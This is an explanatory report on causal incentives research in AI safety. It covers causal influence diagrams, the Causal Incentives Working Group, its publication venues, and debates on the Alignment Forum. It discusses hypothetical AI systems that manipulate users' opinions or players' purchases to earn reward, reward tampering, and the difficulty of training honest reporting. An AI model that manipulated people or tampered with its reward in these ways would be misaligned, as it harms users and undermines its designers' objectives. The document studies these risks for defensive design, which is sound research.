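# Publishing causal incentives research in academic venues and on the Alignment Forum

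## The research, the group and its two places of publication

Causal incentives research is a line of work in AI safety that uses diagrams of cause and effect to work out what an AI system has an incentive to do. For example, a recommendation system that is rewarded for clicks may do better if its users' opinions become more predictable, and researchers can use a diagram to spot that possibility before anyone trains the system. The first papers appeared in 2019. By 2026 the researchers behind them, many at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind or at the University of Oxford, had written about two dozen, mainly for academic conferences and journals. They also explained some of the results on the Alignment Forum, a public website for technical research on AI alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend. Only approved members can post there directly.

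### Reading a causal influence diagram

Decision analysts have long used influence diagrams to help people make better decisions. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) instead used them to predict the behaviour of machine-learning systems trained on an objective. They also assumed that the arrows reflect the causal structure of the environment, which an ordinary influence diagram does not require. The resulting causal influence diagram (CID) is a causal graph whose nodes represent an agent's decisions, its utilities and ordinary variables.

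*Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, a 2021 forum post by Everitt, Carey and colleagues, introduces the method with a one-step decision problem that needs only four nodes. The agent finds the world in state S1 and takes action A1. The world then moves to state S2, and the agent receives reward R2. By convention, the action is a decision node drawn as a square, the reward is a utility node drawn as a diamond, and the two states are ordinary variables drawn with rounded edges.

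Causal arrows run from S1 and A1 to S2, because the old state and the action together produce the new state, and from S2 to R2, because the new state determines the reward. The remaining arrow, from S1 to A1, is an information link, meaning that the agent knows S1 when it chooses A1. If a designer deletes that link, the world works as before, but the agent has to choose without knowing S1.

The picture alone shows that the agent may want to know S1, because its best action may change when S1 changes. The agent might also gain if S1 were different, but it cannot change S1, since no arrows lead to it from the action. The agent cannot know S2 and R2 before it acts, but it can influence them and may benefit from doing so. The group says that S2 and R2 carry an instrumental control incentive, meaning an incentive to influence a variable as a means to more utility.

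Formally, a CID is a directed graph without cycles in which utility nodes have no outgoing arrows. It contains no numbers. A structural causal influence model (SCIM) adds the functions and probabilities that determine every variable except the decisions. Everitt and colleagues write a SCIM as a tuple ⟨G, E, F, P⟩. G is the diagram. E holds one outside source of randomness for each variable. F holds a function for each non-decision variable, which computes its value from its parents in the graph and its own random source. P gives the probabilities of the random sources, which are independent of one another. The decision has no function until the agent selects one, called its policy. A policy is optimal if it maximizes expected total utility.

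A simple example shows why the two levels need separate names. Suppose S1 is a fair coin, the action is a guess of heads or tails, and the reward is 1 for a correct guess and 0 otherwise. An agent that sees the coin always gets 1, while an agent that doesn't see it gets 1/2 on average, so the information link adds 1/2 to the average reward. Now suppose we keep the same four nodes and arrows but change one function so that guessing heads always gives a reward of 1. The agent can then get 1 with or without the link, so it has no incentive to know S1. The diagram shows only that such an incentive is possible, and whether it exists depends on the functions specified in the SCIM.

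Much of the group's theory consists of graphical criteria. A graphical criterion is a test for whether an incentive can be present, using only the arrows of a diagram. It is sound if every incentive it rules out is absent, and complete if it rules out every incentive that the graph alone can rule out. Earlier writers on influence diagrams had already proved soundness for the value of knowing a variable before deciding. *Agent Incentives* gave the first correct proof of completeness for problems with a single decision. The proof takes any diagram in which the test fails to rule the incentive out and constructs a SCIM on that diagram in which the agent loses utility if it cannot observe the variable.

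One of the paper's examples shows how designers might use such a test. A university trains a model to predict applicants' grades from their gender and their high school. In the diagram, race influences which school a student attends, the school influences the student's education, and education influences the grade. Gender influences none of these, so under the criterion, including it as an input cannot improve the predictions. Race is not an input, but an optimal model may still respond to it, because race affects the school and the school helps to predict the grade. Removing the school as an input would make a response to race impossible, but it would also make the predictions less accurate if the school carries useful information.

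### The Causal Incentives Working Group

The research is older than the group. In the acknowledgements to his Oxford doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, Carey (2024) recalls talking with Tom Everitt in 2019 at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre at Oxford. They discussed the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal models and how they might bear on AI safety. By then DeepMind researchers were already publishing. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) came out that February as a preprint, a paper made public, usually on arXiv, before or without peer review. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019), by four DeepMind researchers, followed in June. It presents the leading proposals for safe general-purpose AI in the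 same notation so that readers can compare their assumptions.

According to the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), FHI's Ryan Carey and DeepMind's Everitt founded the Causal Incentives Working Group in late 2020 with other researchers from Oxford and the University of Toronto. Carey was also a doctoral student in statistics under Robin Evans, according to his profile at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Open Philanthropy funded his studies. *Agent Incentives*, which merged two earlier preprints, shows the mix of the early membership in its five authors' affiliations, which were DeepMind, Oxford, the University of Toronto and Toronto's Vector Institute.

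Membership of the Causal Incentives Working Group has stayed loose. Its website describes it as a collection of researchers and invites anyone working on a related topic to write to Everitt about joining its meetings. In practice, co-authorship is the clearest evidence of who belongs, and it has shifted. A 2025 paper might have only DeepMind authors, while a 2026 preprint has a first author at the London School of Economics and two co-authors without an institution.

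### How a conference or journal accepts a paper

In computer science, a conference paper usually counts as a finished publication, whereas most other sciences would expect a journal article. The large AI conferences, among them AAAI, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, each set one main submission deadline a year. Authors submit papers without their names, and several anonymous reviewers from the field score each paper on matters such as correctness, novelty and clarity. The authors may write a short reply, which a more senior reviewer weighs along with the scores. The programme chairs then decide, typically some months after the deadline. The large conferences accept roughly a fifth to a third of submissions. Authors commonly revise a rejected paper and submit it to the next suitable conference.

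Conferences also limit length. The paper by Everitt and colleagues on agent incentives fills nine pages of the AAAI proceedings, and the longer proofs are in appendices to the preprint. Journals allow longer papers. *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) fills 33 pages of the philosophy journal *Synthese*, where it appeared in the same year. Journals also generally have no annual deadline, and their editors can ask for several rounds of revision, so publication may take a year or longer.

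Workshops are smaller meetings attached to a conference, with lighter review, and authors can usually submit the same work to a main conference afterwards. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) presents a measure of how goal-directed an agent is. It appeared at an ICML 2024 workshop, then in the main track of NeurIPS later that year.

### How the Alignment Forum works

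The Alignment Forum opened in a test version in July 2018 and launched officially on 29 October, according to a chronology on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site. It replaced the Agent Foundations Forum, which dated from around 2015. In *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, Habryka (2018) presented it as a hub for technical alignment research and said that a core goal was to make it easier for new people to start. The team behind LessWrong, an older and much broader discussion site, built the forum. The two sites share a database, and everything posted on the Alignment Forum also appears on LessWrong.

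Anyone can read the Alignment Forum, but only members can post and comment there without prior review. Its FAQ, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, last revised in about 2021, puts the membership at 50 to 100 people. To join, a person needs several existing members to be enthusiastic about their work; working on alignment for a living is not enough. Members can also promote other people's posts and comments from LessWrong to the forum. Non-members can post on LessWrong and may have their work promoted, or they can submit directly to the forum and wait, perhaps a few days, for a decision.

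Readers judge a post's quality mostly after publication. They vote posts and comments up or down, and the votes affect a post's prominence on the site and its author's reputation score. Readers also ask questions and raise objections in the comments, under their account names, and authors can reply or correct the post. The FAQ calls this distributed rating a form of peer review and argues that a good online forum now serves the field better than a journal or conference would. By its count, several hundred researchers had contributed about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments in almost three years.

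Conference reviewers judge each paper without seeing the author's name, whereas the Alignment Forum vets a person once and then lets them publish at will. An established member, such as a DeepMind researcher, can post a result for alignment readers the day it is ready, but the same result may need two or three attempts to get into a conference.

### The papers and their posts

The working group's website lists its papers and marks those that have a "summary" (a blog post) or a thread of tweets. Some of these posts appeared elsewhere before they reached the forum, such as *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, which was first on DeepMind's safety research blog. A companion post is a forum post in which a paper's authors explain it to alignment readers.

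In April 2025, the latest papers on the website's list were from early 2024. One of the last entries, *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), proves that any agent able to adapt to a wide range of changes in its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it.

Several later papers continue in this direction. Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025), in *General agents need world models*, proved that an agent that can handle many multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that an observer can extract this model from the agent's behaviour. The preprint is now titled *General agents contain world models*. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, derived bounds on how well anyone can predict such an agent in a new environment from its past behaviour. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness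 of Large Language Models* (2025) moves from theory to language models. The older work on graphical criteria also continued in *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (2024), a chapter of Carey's thesis.

The newest paper returns to CIDs to study how to train a system to report honestly what it knows, including things its developers cannot check. Alignment researchers had posed this problem informally. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) represent the developers' ignorance by a missing arrow. For example, if nobody measures sunshine, no arrow can run from sunshine to the reward for a weather-reporting system. They prove that no training strategy that relies on feedback and looks only at behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even when every piece of feedback in training is correct.

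In the table, "none listed" means that the group's website gives no summary for the paper. "None known" applies to papers missing from the website's list and is weaker evidence that no summary exists.

| Year | Paper | Venue | Companion post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | *Understanding Agent Incentives, Part I* | Preprint | Yes |
| 2019 | *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks* | Workshop at IJCAI | None listed |
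| 2020 | Carey and colleagues, *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* | Workshop at AAAI | Yes |
| 2021 | *Agent Incentives* | AAAI | Yes |
| 2021 | Langlois and Everitt, *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* | AAAI | Yes |
| 2021 | Hammond and colleagues, *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* | AAMAS | Yes |
| 2021 | *Reward tampering problems and solutions* | *Synthese* | Yes, two |
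| 2021 | Fox and colleagues, *PyCID* | SciPy | Shared post only |
| 2022 | Van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* | AAAI | None listed |
| 2022 | Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* | AAAI | None listed |
| 2022 | Ashurst and colleagues, *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions* | AAAI | None listed |
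| 2022 | Richens, Beard and Thompson, *Counterfactual Harm* | NeurIPS | None listed |
| 2023 | Kenton and colleagues, *Discovering Agents* | *Artificial Intelligence* | Yes |
| 2023 | Hammond and colleagues, *Reasoning about Causality in Games* | *Artificial Intelligence* | Tweets only |
| 2023 | Carey and Everitt, *Human Control* | UAI | None listed |
| 2023 | Ward and colleagues, *Honesty Is the Best Policy* | NeurIPS | None listed |
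| 2023 | Fox and colleagues, *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* | TARK | None listed |
| 2023 | MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* | Preprint | None listed |
| 2024 | Ward and colleagues, *The Reasons that Agents Act* | AAMAS | Tweets only |
| 2024 | *Robust agents learn causal world models* | ICLR | Tweets only |
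| 2024 | *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information* | Preprint, thesis chapter | None known |
| 2024 | *Measuring Goal-Directedness* | NeurIPS | None known |
| 2025 | *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* | Preprint | None known |
| 2025 | *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* | ICML | None known |
| 2025 | *General agents need world models* | ICML | None known |
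| 2026 | *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* | Preprint | None known |

The group published most often at AAAI, with five main-conference papers, all from 2021 and 2022. Later papers went more often to machine-learning conferences, with three at NeurIPS between 2022 and 2024, one at ICLR and two at ICML. Two papers appeared at AAMAS, a conference on multi-agent systems. Three appeared in journals, and ML Anthology's page on Jonathan Richens lists one of these, *Discovering Agents*, as a reprinted abstract at AAAI 2024. The preprint of the 2020 workshop paper grew into *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact*, a journal-length manuscript that was still in review when Carey submitted his thesis in June 2024.

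The posts mainly cover the group's early papers. Of the eight papers from 2019 to 2021, seven had their own post or were covered in *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, which included all five papers from 2021. Of the twelve papers the website lists for 2022 to 2024, only *Discovering Agents* had a post. The three AAAI papers from 2022 had none, and neither did the group's papers on human control and on deception, though both subjects are close to forum readers' concerns.

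In 2023 the group closed part of the gap with a sequence of posts called *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, based on a tutorial at the UAI conference. Each post explains a theme and draws on several papers. The fourth, by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, is about incentives. Richens's forum profile shows two posts, both from this sequence, and nothing on his ICLR or ICML papers.

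## How the definition of a control incentive changed

The group took about two years to settle what it means for an agent to have an incentive to control something. Its first definition, in 2019, included variables the agent cannot affect. A narrower definition followed in 2020. In January 2021 two forum readers objected to a safety technique that relied on this definition, and within weeks the concept had its present name, the instrumental control incentive.

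### Observation and intervention incentives

In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) asked what an agent would like to know before it makes a decision and what it would like to control. Their running example is a machine-learning system that recommends a calorie intake to improve a user's fitness. The best intake depends on the user's physical activity, which the system cannot observe, so it relies on the step count from a fitness tracker. The tracker also gives it a rough estimate of walking distance, calculated from the step count alone.

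An agent has an observation incentive for a variable X if it can achieve strictly higher expected utility with an information link from X to its decision than without one. The recommendation system would gain from seeing the user's physical activity, and it does gain from seeing the step count. It gains nothing from the distance estimate, because the estimate adds no information to the step count.

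The graphical criterion for this incentive uses d-separation, a standard test of whether one variable in a causal graph can carry information about another, given what an observer already knows. Information can travel along a chain of arrows, or between two effects of a common cause, unless the observer already knows the variable in the middle. Two unrelated causes of a common effect become informative about each other once the observer knows the effect. For example, a homeowner who hears the burglar alarm and then learns of an earthquake has less reason to suspect a burglar. Two variables are d-connected if information can travel along at least one route between them. A diagram allows an observation incentive on X exactly when X is d-connected to a utility node downstream of the decision, given the decision and the agent's other observations. The only route from the distance estimate to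 fitness runs through the step count, which the system already knows, so the two are not d-connected.

An intervention incentive concerns control. Imagine that someone may replace the rule that determines X with any other rule c, and that the agent then picks the policy π that works best with it. Writing V for expected utility, the agent has an intervention incentive on X if

max over π and c of V(π, c) > max over π of V(π).

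To apply the criterion, a designer first deletes the information links from observations that cannot help the agent, such as the distance estimate. The diagram allows an intervention incentive on X exactly when a directed path from X to a utility node remains.

That path may pass through the agent's own decision, so Everitt and colleagues separated incentives for direct control from incentives for information. Extra physical activity would improve fitness directly, whereas better tracker firmware would improve it through the agent's decision, because a more accurate step count allows a better recommendation. Some variables are worth observing but not controlling. Dirty gym clothes suggest that the user has exercised, but dirtying them some other way would not make the user fitter.

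The 2019 definition does not require that the agent be able to influence X, which Carey and colleagues identified as a fault in 2020. A chess program would win if its opponent resigned immediately, so under that definition it has an intervention incentive on the resignation, even though none of its moves can cause it. In the diagram, an arrow runs from the resignation to winning, but no path runs from the program's move to the resignation. The "incentive" therefore does not help a designer predict how the program will play.

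The 2019 preprint already contains a version of this point. Everitt and colleagues noted that an agent might do better under weaker gravity but can do nothing about gravity. They also argued that such cases matter because a diagram only approximates reality. A designer may draw no arrow from an agent's actions to its reward mechanism and later discover that the agent can influence it. In Super Mario, for instance, the right sequence of button presses can make the game run arbitrary code. A designer can therefore treat an incentive on a variable the agent seems unable to influence as a reason to protect that variable.

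The broad definition made some safety arguments clumsy. One of the preprint's applications is a question-answering system that earns reward when its predictions come true. It might do well by making self-fulfilling prophecies. If it predicts that a company will go bankrupt, investors may flee and bankrupt the company. The researcher Stuart Armstrong had proposed a remedy, the counterfactual oracle, in which the operators toss a biased coin after each question. On heads, they read the answer and set the reward to 0. On tails, nobody reads the answer, and a machine later compares it with what happened and gives a reward of 1 or −1. The system has no incentive to influence the world on heads. On tails it still has an intervention incentive, but its unread answer has no effect, so the argument for safety has to treat incentive and ability separately.

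### The control incentive of 2020

The narrower definition came in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, which LCFI's profile of Ryan Carey lists as a paper for SafeAI, a workshop at the AAAI conference. It combines incentive and ability in a single condition. Let X_d be the value that X would take if the agent made decision d. Let U_{X_d} be the total utility if X took that value while the agent's actual decision stayed the same, so that d affects utility only through X. A SCIM has a control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, there are a decision context (a set of values that the agent may observe before choosing) and an alternative decision d such that

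E[U | context] ≠ E[U_{X_d} | context].

Suppose a recommendation system can show a political or an apolitical post. The political post polarises the user, and a polarised user clicks on it 80% of the time, while a user who was not polarised would click on it 50% of the time. The apolitical post gets clicks 60% of the time, so the optimal policy is to show the political post, with 0.8 expected clicks. The test for a control incentive on the user's opinion is whether expected clicks would change if the system still showed the political post but the user had the opinion that the apolitical post would have left them with. Expected clicks would fall to 0.5, so the system has a control incentive on opinion.

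The condition requires only that the two sides differ, so it also covers effects that the agent would rather avoid. Suppose a driver gains 10 units of utility from taking a motorway but pays a toll of 3, while the back road is free and provides no utility. The motorway is optimal, with a utility of 7. If the driver took the motorway but paid the back road's toll of zero, the utility would be 10. These utilities differ, so under this definition the driver has a control incentive on the toll, even though the driver would prefer not to pay it.

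The graphical criterion is simpler than the one from 2019. A diagram with one decision allows a control incentive on X exactly when it contains a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node. No such path runs from the chess program's move through the opponent's immediate resignation. The counterfactual oracle's answer has no such path through the world either, because on heads no arrow reaches the reward, and on tails no arrow runs from the answer to the world.

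The proof of soundness assumes that the path is missing. Then either the decision cannot affect X, so X_d always equals X, or X cannot affect any utility. In both cases, replacing X with X_d leaves expected utility unchanged, so the condition fails in every SCIM on that diagram.

To prove completeness, Carey and colleagues took an arbitrary diagram that contains the path and built a SCIM on it that has the incentive. Every variable is 0 or 1. Each variable on the path after the decision copies the one before it, and all variables off the path are 0. The utility at the end of the path then equals the decision, so the only optimal decision is 1, which gives a utility of 1. If d is 0, X becomes 0, every later variable on the path copies it, and the utility falls to 0. This change in utility means the incentive is present. The construction is artificial, but it shows that no test based on the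 arrows alone could rule out more cases.

The same preprint introduced response incentives. A policy responds to a variable if changing that variable would sometimes change the decision, and a response incentive exists if every optimal policy responds. Carey and colleagues connected response incentives to counterfactual fairness, an existing standard under which a decision is unfair if it would have been different had a protected attribute, such as the person's race, been different. They proved that some optimal policy is counterfactually fair exactly when there is no response incentive on the protected attribute.

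They illustrated the theorem with a car accident predictor whose only inputs are marital status and home address. An optimal predictor can ignore marital status because it is a useless input, but may respond to race, which affects where people live and so how many accidents get recorded. Gender and race play the same respective roles in the grade example. Age affects accidents but has no path to the prediction, so the predictor cannot respond to it.

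The older observation incentive gives different results on the same diagram. The predictor would gain from knowing age, but not from knowing race once it has the address. A test that requires both incentives would find no incentive for unfairness towards any of the three attributes. The right test depends on whether one objects to a predictor that reacts to race through an address or only to one that tries to infer race.

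The preprint's safety example was a recommendation system rewarded for clicks. A path runs from posts through the user's opinions to clicks, so the criterion allows a control incentive on those opinions. Carey and colleagues saw little hope of stopping posts from influencing opinions, so they proposed rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. The arrow from posts to changed opinions stays, but no arrow leads from changed opinions to the reward, so the control incentive disappears.

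### Armstrong and Gorman's objection

In January 2021 Armstrong, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, and his co-author Rebecca Gorman argued on the Alignment Forum that this redesign can fail. In their example, a mobile game company matches a beginner with a stronger player who owns an expensive weapon, so that the beginner loses, blames the loss on the weapon and buys one. The matching system earns reward for purchases, and it can get them by changing how the player ranks the weapons. The redesign would instead reward the system for the purchases the player would make with their original ranking.

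Armstrong and Gorman first described a case where this works. A longsword and a flashy, more expensive sword are equally good, and the player knows it. Facing an opponent with the flashy sword would convince the player that it is better. Both opponents teach the player the same thing about fighting, that swords are useful. With the original ranking, the player would buy the cheaper longsword in both cases, so the system gains nothing by choosing the opponent with the flashy sword. The system can still choose the manipulative match, but the redesign removes a reason to do so.

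They then replaced the flashy sword with a mace. Maces and swords call for different skills, and a player who watches a mace in use starts learning to fight with one. The choice of opponent now changes the player's skills as well as their ranking. With invented prices of $5 for the longsword and $20 for the mace, the system's data look like this:

| Opponent's weapon | Skills the player learns | Player's ranking | Purchase |
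|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | Sword | Equal | $5 |
| Mace | Mace | Mace is better | $20 |
| Mace | Mace | Equal | Never observed |

The redesigned objective depends on the last row, because the system must predict what a player with mace skills and the original ranking would buy. If the ranking drives purchases, the player buys the longsword and the redesign works, but if skills drive purchases, the player buys the mace and the system keeps matching beginners with mace owners as before. Both explanations fit every match the system has seen. More matches of the same kind would not distinguish them, because skills and ranking always change together.

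A real system would have more varied data, but Armstrong and Gorman still expected problems. The rare players who watch a mace and keep their original ranking may be unusual in other ways. One might be an artist who ignores the weapons' power and buys the mace for its looks. The system would then choose everyone's opponents based on the artist's behaviour. More generally, they argued that if X shares information with another variable that the agent still influences, a counterfactual objective may leave the manipulation in place or make the agent unpredictable.

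They pointed to counterfactuals about random future events as a safer option. The agent's present decisions carry no information about such an event, so no other variable can serve as a proxy for it. The coin in the counterfactual oracle works similarly.

The criterion applies to a diagram and its associated functions, and it correctly implies that the redesigned objective gives no control incentive on the ranking. The objection is that a system trained on data may not learn those functions, which does not contradict the theorem. Carey and colleagues had raised this danger when they proposed the redesign, writing that the absence of an incentive means little in practice if one variable can serve as a proxy for another. Armstrong and Gorman added a worked case and explained why the data are not enough to determine which model is right.

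Koen Holtman, an independent researcher who commented at length under the post, found the example's diagrams odd. They show the player's skills and ranking as the only two routes from the match to purchases. But if an opponent wins and steals everything the player owns, the player also has to buy replacements. The diagrams also lack an arrow between skills and ranking, although the argument depends on that link. Holtman added arrows for both links and then applied the redesign twice, so that the objective used the player's original skills as well as the original ranking. He thought this partly solved the problem of improbable counterfactuals.

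Designers could keep finding routes and treating each one this way, but each step would make the system less able to raise purchases. Holtman observed that it would then be simpler to pick opponents with a random number generator.

### Holtman's example in numbers

In another comment Holtman returned to the original recommendation system and asked whether the redesign stops it from manipulating opinions. He imagined a system that picks five posts in advance and suggests them one after another. The user either clicks on the next suggestion or leaves the site. The user clicks on a cat post with probability 50% and on a first panda post with probability 40%, but a user who clicks on a panda post becomes so fond of pandas that they click on every later one.

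Holtman gave the probabilities, and the expected number of clicks follows from them. With five cat posts, the user makes the first click with probability 0.5, the second with probability 0.5², and so on:

0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625 + 0.03125 ≈ 0.97.

With five panda posts, the user leaves at once with probability 0.6 and otherwise clicks all five times, which gives an average of 0.4 × 5 = 2 clicks. No mixture of cats and pandas gets more, so a system that maximises real clicks shows pandas and changes the opinions of 40% of its users.

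The redesigned system predicts clicks from the user's original opinions. It therefore gives every panda post a 40% chance, including those that come after the first click:

0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 + 0.0256 + 0.01024 ≈ 0.66.

Cats still come to 0.97 by its reckoning, so it shows cats.

| Posts | Real expected clicks | Clicks predicted from original opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Five cats | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Five pandas | 2.00 | 0.66 |

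In this example, the redesign does what Carey and colleagues intended but loses about half the clicks. Holtman described the effect as a kind of myopia, because the system does less to change the user's mind than it would need to do to get the most clicks.

The result depends on cats being more popular at the start. Suppose the first panda post had a 60% chance of a click instead of 40%. Using users' original opinions, the redesigned system would predict about 1.38 clicks for five pandas and, as before, 0.97 for five cats. It would show pandas and change the opinions of 60% of its users, but it would still have no control incentive on opinion, because its calculation leaves out that change. Holtman made the same point with a more extreme case, in which every available post changes opinions, so the user's opinions will change whatever the objective is. He read the arrow from posts to opinions,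 which is still in the diagram, as a warning of such side effects.

He also doubted that anyone could build the redesigned system well. The system needs an accurate model of each user's opinions before they saw the posts, and a company would have to estimate those opinions from many users' clicks. Pooling the clicks makes it hard to tell original opinions from changed ones. Carey and colleagues had suggested training the prediction model on one post per user, or assuming that one post does not affect clicks on the next. Holtman thought the assumption was false in practice. Showing each user one post would work, but would leave so little training data that the recommendations might become much worse.

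### The reply and the new name

Everitt answered Armstrong and Gorman in the comments. He agreed that an agent with no control incentive on X may still influence X as a side effect of pursuing its real objective, especially when X and the utility are statistically dependent. He wrote that control incentives capture the agent's instrumental goals. To make the distinction clearer, the group now preferred the term "instrumental control incentive", which it used in a paper accepted by AAAI and just posted on arXiv.

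Armstrong reported that Gorman liked the name, which she thought was closer to how control theory uses the term. He did not think it settled the matter, and replied that when two variables share information, the agent can learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating X. Everitt granted that there might be "some interesting subtleties lurking there", and their exchange ended. The new name guards against reading "no control incentive" as "no influence", but it does not address systems that have learned the wrong model from their data, as in the mace example.

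Holtman had drawn a similar distinction in his recent work on counterfactual planning. He wrote that removing a path from a diagram eliminates a "direct incentive" but may leave "indirect incentives" through other paths, so he preferred to say that the technique "suppresses" an incentive. In the 2019 preprint, "direct" had instead meant that an intervention helps the agent without passing through its decision, and "indirect" that it helps by improving the agent's information.

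The accepted paper was *Agent Incentives*, which merges the 2019 and 2020 preprints. Everitt and colleagues kept the broad 2019 concepts but renamed them value of information and value of control, the terms decision analysts already used. They also gave earlier researchers more credit. In the 2019 preprint they had written that no graphical criterion for intervention incentives existed before, but the conference paper cites an incomplete criterion for value of control from 1986. The paper also includes the two concepts from 2020, making four in all.

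| Question about a variable X | 2019 | 2020 | AAAI 2021 | The diagram allows it exactly when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would the agent gain by knowing X before it decides? | Observation incentive | | Value of information | X is d-connected to a utility downstream of the decision, given the decision and the other observations |
| Would the agent gain if it could also set X? | Intervention incentive | | Value of control | A directed path runs from X to a utility, after deletion of useless information links |
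| Does every optimal policy respond to X? | | Response incentive | Response incentive | A directed path runs from X to the decision, after the same deletion |
| Can the agent influence its utility through X? | | Control incentive | Instrumental control incentive | A directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility |

Everitt and colleagues describe the instrumental control incentive as a hybrid of value of control and responsiveness, an older term for whether a decision affects a variable. Both parts matter in the chess example, because the opponent's immediate resignation has value of control but the program's move does not affect it.

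### What the objection could have changed

AAAI took submissions for its 2021 conference in September 2020 and announced its decisions in December. Armstrong and Gorman posted their objection in January 2021, so it cannot have influenced the submitted paper or the decision to accept it. The definition and the path criterion had appeared even earlier, in the 2020 preprint.

The change of name is harder to date. Authors can revise an accepted paper before they submit the final text, and the arXiv version came out at the start of February, after the objection. The proceedings followed on 18 May, and the official AAAI record shows the new term in the abstract. Everitt wrote that the group had changed the name "for this reason", meaning the difference between instrumental goals and side effects. He may have meant that the objection prompted the change, or that the group had already made it with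 the same problem in mind. The dates fit both readings, but an earlier draft with or without the new term could decide between them.

The group was hearing from both critics before the forum discussion. The acknowledgements of the 2019 preprint thank Armstrong, along with Paul Christiano, whose objection about actor-critic systems led to a separate journal paper. The acknowledgements of the 2020 preprint thank Holtman for feedback. *Agent Incentives* also cites work by Armstrong and by Holtman among the research that causal influence diagrams had already helped. An idea that first appeared publicly in the forum discussion may therefore have come up earlier in private.

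### Impact incentives

The group later defined an impact incentive, which covers influence on a variable both as a means to utility and as a side effect of optimal behaviour. The definition appears in the third arXiv version of the 2020 preprint, retitled *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact*. In the variation on Holtman's example where pandas start out at 60%, the redesigned system has no instrumental control incentive on the user's opinion, but it does have an impact on it, because the optimal choice is to show pandas and the pandas change people's minds.

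An instrumental control incentive requires a directed path from the decision through X to a utility, while an impact requires only a path from the decision to X, because a side effect need not contribute to the agent's utility. Designers can rule out the instrumental incentive by deleting the arrow from changed opinions to reward, but this does not rule out an impact.

Everitt had conceded this gap in his reply to Armstrong and Gorman. Their discussion plausibly contributed to the new concept, since it came first and dealt with much the same subject, but this is an inference. AI safety researchers were already working on impact measures, which penalise an agent for large effects on its surroundings, and Carey uses one of them to illustrate the concept in his doctoral thesis. Impact incentives also do not resolve Armstrong's remaining worry, because they too describe what is optimal in a given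 model, and the matching system may have learned a different one.

The retitled paper is the third chapter of Carey's thesis. He describes the chapter as an extended, journal-style version of *Agent Incentives*. It has sections on materiality (whether an agent loses utility when it cannot see an observation), response incentives, instrumental control incentives and impact incentives. It does not have sections on value of information and value of control, which were two of the four main topics in the conference paper. A new section on intent covers whether an agent chose its policy because of an outcome. The toll example shows that the 2020 condition does not make this distinction.

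Another new section extends the theory to agents that make several decisions, using a combination lock as an example. The conference paper had covered only single decisions, and argued that this was enough for many machine-learning problems because one can treat the choice of a whole policy as a single decision. Holtman had raised the same limit on the forum in 2021, when he named the step from one action to many as the main difference between his work and the 2020 preprint.

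The journal version seems never to have come out. Carey listed the paper as in review without naming a journal, and no published article is known. According to the arXiv abstract, the paper extends two conference publications, but the abstract gives one of them the paper's own new title, apparently by mistake. The instrumental control incentive thus appeared in a reviewed conference paper, while the impact incentive is known only from a preprint and a thesis chapter that Carey's examiners read.

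## How an objection about actor-critic systems became a journal paper

In 2019 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano privately questioned whether incentives read off a CID are reliable. His example was an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards by trial and error. One apparently reasonable diagram of such a system wrongly implies that it has no incentive to influence its surroundings or its reward. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) made the objection public and answered it with a causal definition of an agent and a procedure for working out which variables in a system are decisions and which are utilities.

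### Why the diagram misleads

An actor-critic system has two components that learn. The critic estimates how much reward each available action would bring. The actor chooses the action, and training pushes it towards actions that the critic rates highly. The action changes the state of the world, and the new state determines the reward. Training then uses the actual reward to correct the critic.

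Kenton and colleagues describe one step of this process with six variables:

- Q is the critic's list of estimates, with one number for each action.
- A is the action.
- S is the state that results.
- R is the reward.
- Y is the critic's estimate for the action that the actor took, so Y = Q(A).
- W = −(R − Y)² scores the critic's accuracy. It is 0 for a perfect estimate and negative otherwise.

Arrows run from Q and A to Y, from A to S, from S to R, and from R and Y to W. The misleading diagram has these arrows but only one decision, Q, and one utility, W. It treats the action as an ordinary variable.

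The test for an instrumental control incentive is whether a directed path runs from the decision through a variable to the utility. Here the only directed path from Q to W runs through Y. Neither S nor R is on it, so the test rules out an incentive to influence the state or the reward.

Suppose, however, that one action brings a reward of 1 and another brings 3. An accurate critic estimates 1 and 3, and the actor takes the second action. If the designers change the environment so that the second action brings 0, the critic's estimates become 1 and 0, and the actor switches to the first action. Together the two components pursue reward. The critic's score is 0 in both cases because its estimates are correct, so a diagram that tracks only this score does not show that the system pursues reward.

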